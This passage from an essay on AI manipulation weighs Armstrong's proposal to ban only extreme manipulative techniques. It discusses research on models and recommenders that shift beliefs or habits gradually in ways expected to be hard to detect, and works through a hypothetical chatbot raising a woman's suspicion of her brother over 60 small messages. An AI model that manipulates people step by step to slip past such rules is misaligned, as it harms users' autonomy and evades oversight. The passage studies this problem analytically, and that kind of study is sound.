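Yet these parents would probably agree about a lot. Neither group would want a teacher to beat children until they professed the right belief, forge a historical document, or seek out a grieving pupil because she would be easy to recruit. One reason is that these methods work as well for false beliefs as for true ones, so parents on each side can imagine an opponent using them on their own children.

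Even rules against extreme cases need careful wording. A preacher who tells children that sinners go to hell is warning them if hell exists and frightening them needlessly if it doesn't. A rule against threats would be easier to agree on if it covered only threats that the speaker or his allies would carry out. A rule against exploiting a crisis would have to distinguish recruiting a widow from comforting her, and a missionary may sincerely believe he is doing both.

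### Is it enough to ban the worst practices?

Armstrong suggests forbidding only extreme manipulation, which would make use of this limited agreement because designers could ban certain practices without deciding every case in between. He thinks this would work best for an AI of limited ability, because the ban would push it towards methods less likely to be manipulative. He also suggests giving the AI values close to our own so that it has less need to manipulate us. These suggestions are all tentative, and he acknowledges that banning the extremes may not help.

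The proposal has clear advantages. A designer could write the list with people from several religions and parties and include only what they all reject. A fact-checker can find many of the items, such as invented quotations, in a transcript.

One weakness of banning manipulative techniques is that an AI may not need them to influence people. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested was no more persuasive about policy when instructed to manipulate. A ban might make conversations more pleasant without making the model less influential. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding effective methods that the ban doesn't cover.

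Many small influences can also add up. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but one that plans over many steps could do so gradually, and they expect this behaviour to be harder to detect. The same could happen with a belief. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her brother is stealing from their parents, and each message from a chatbot multiplies the odds by 1.05. No single message moves her by more than about 1.2 percentage points, but after 60 messages the odds have risen from 0.25 to about 4.7, a probability of 82%. Each message might be a fair question or a true remark about his new car, so a ban on extreme practices would not apply to any of them.

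A limit on how far an AI may move someone's beliefs over a year would also restrict honest teaching, which works in small steps too. If the brother really is stealing, 60 true remarks may be how the woman finds out. The religious parents object to what ten years of biology lessons have done to their daughter's faith, though they may not object to any single lesson. So they would want the limit to cover the school, while secular parents would say that the same ten years had given her an education.
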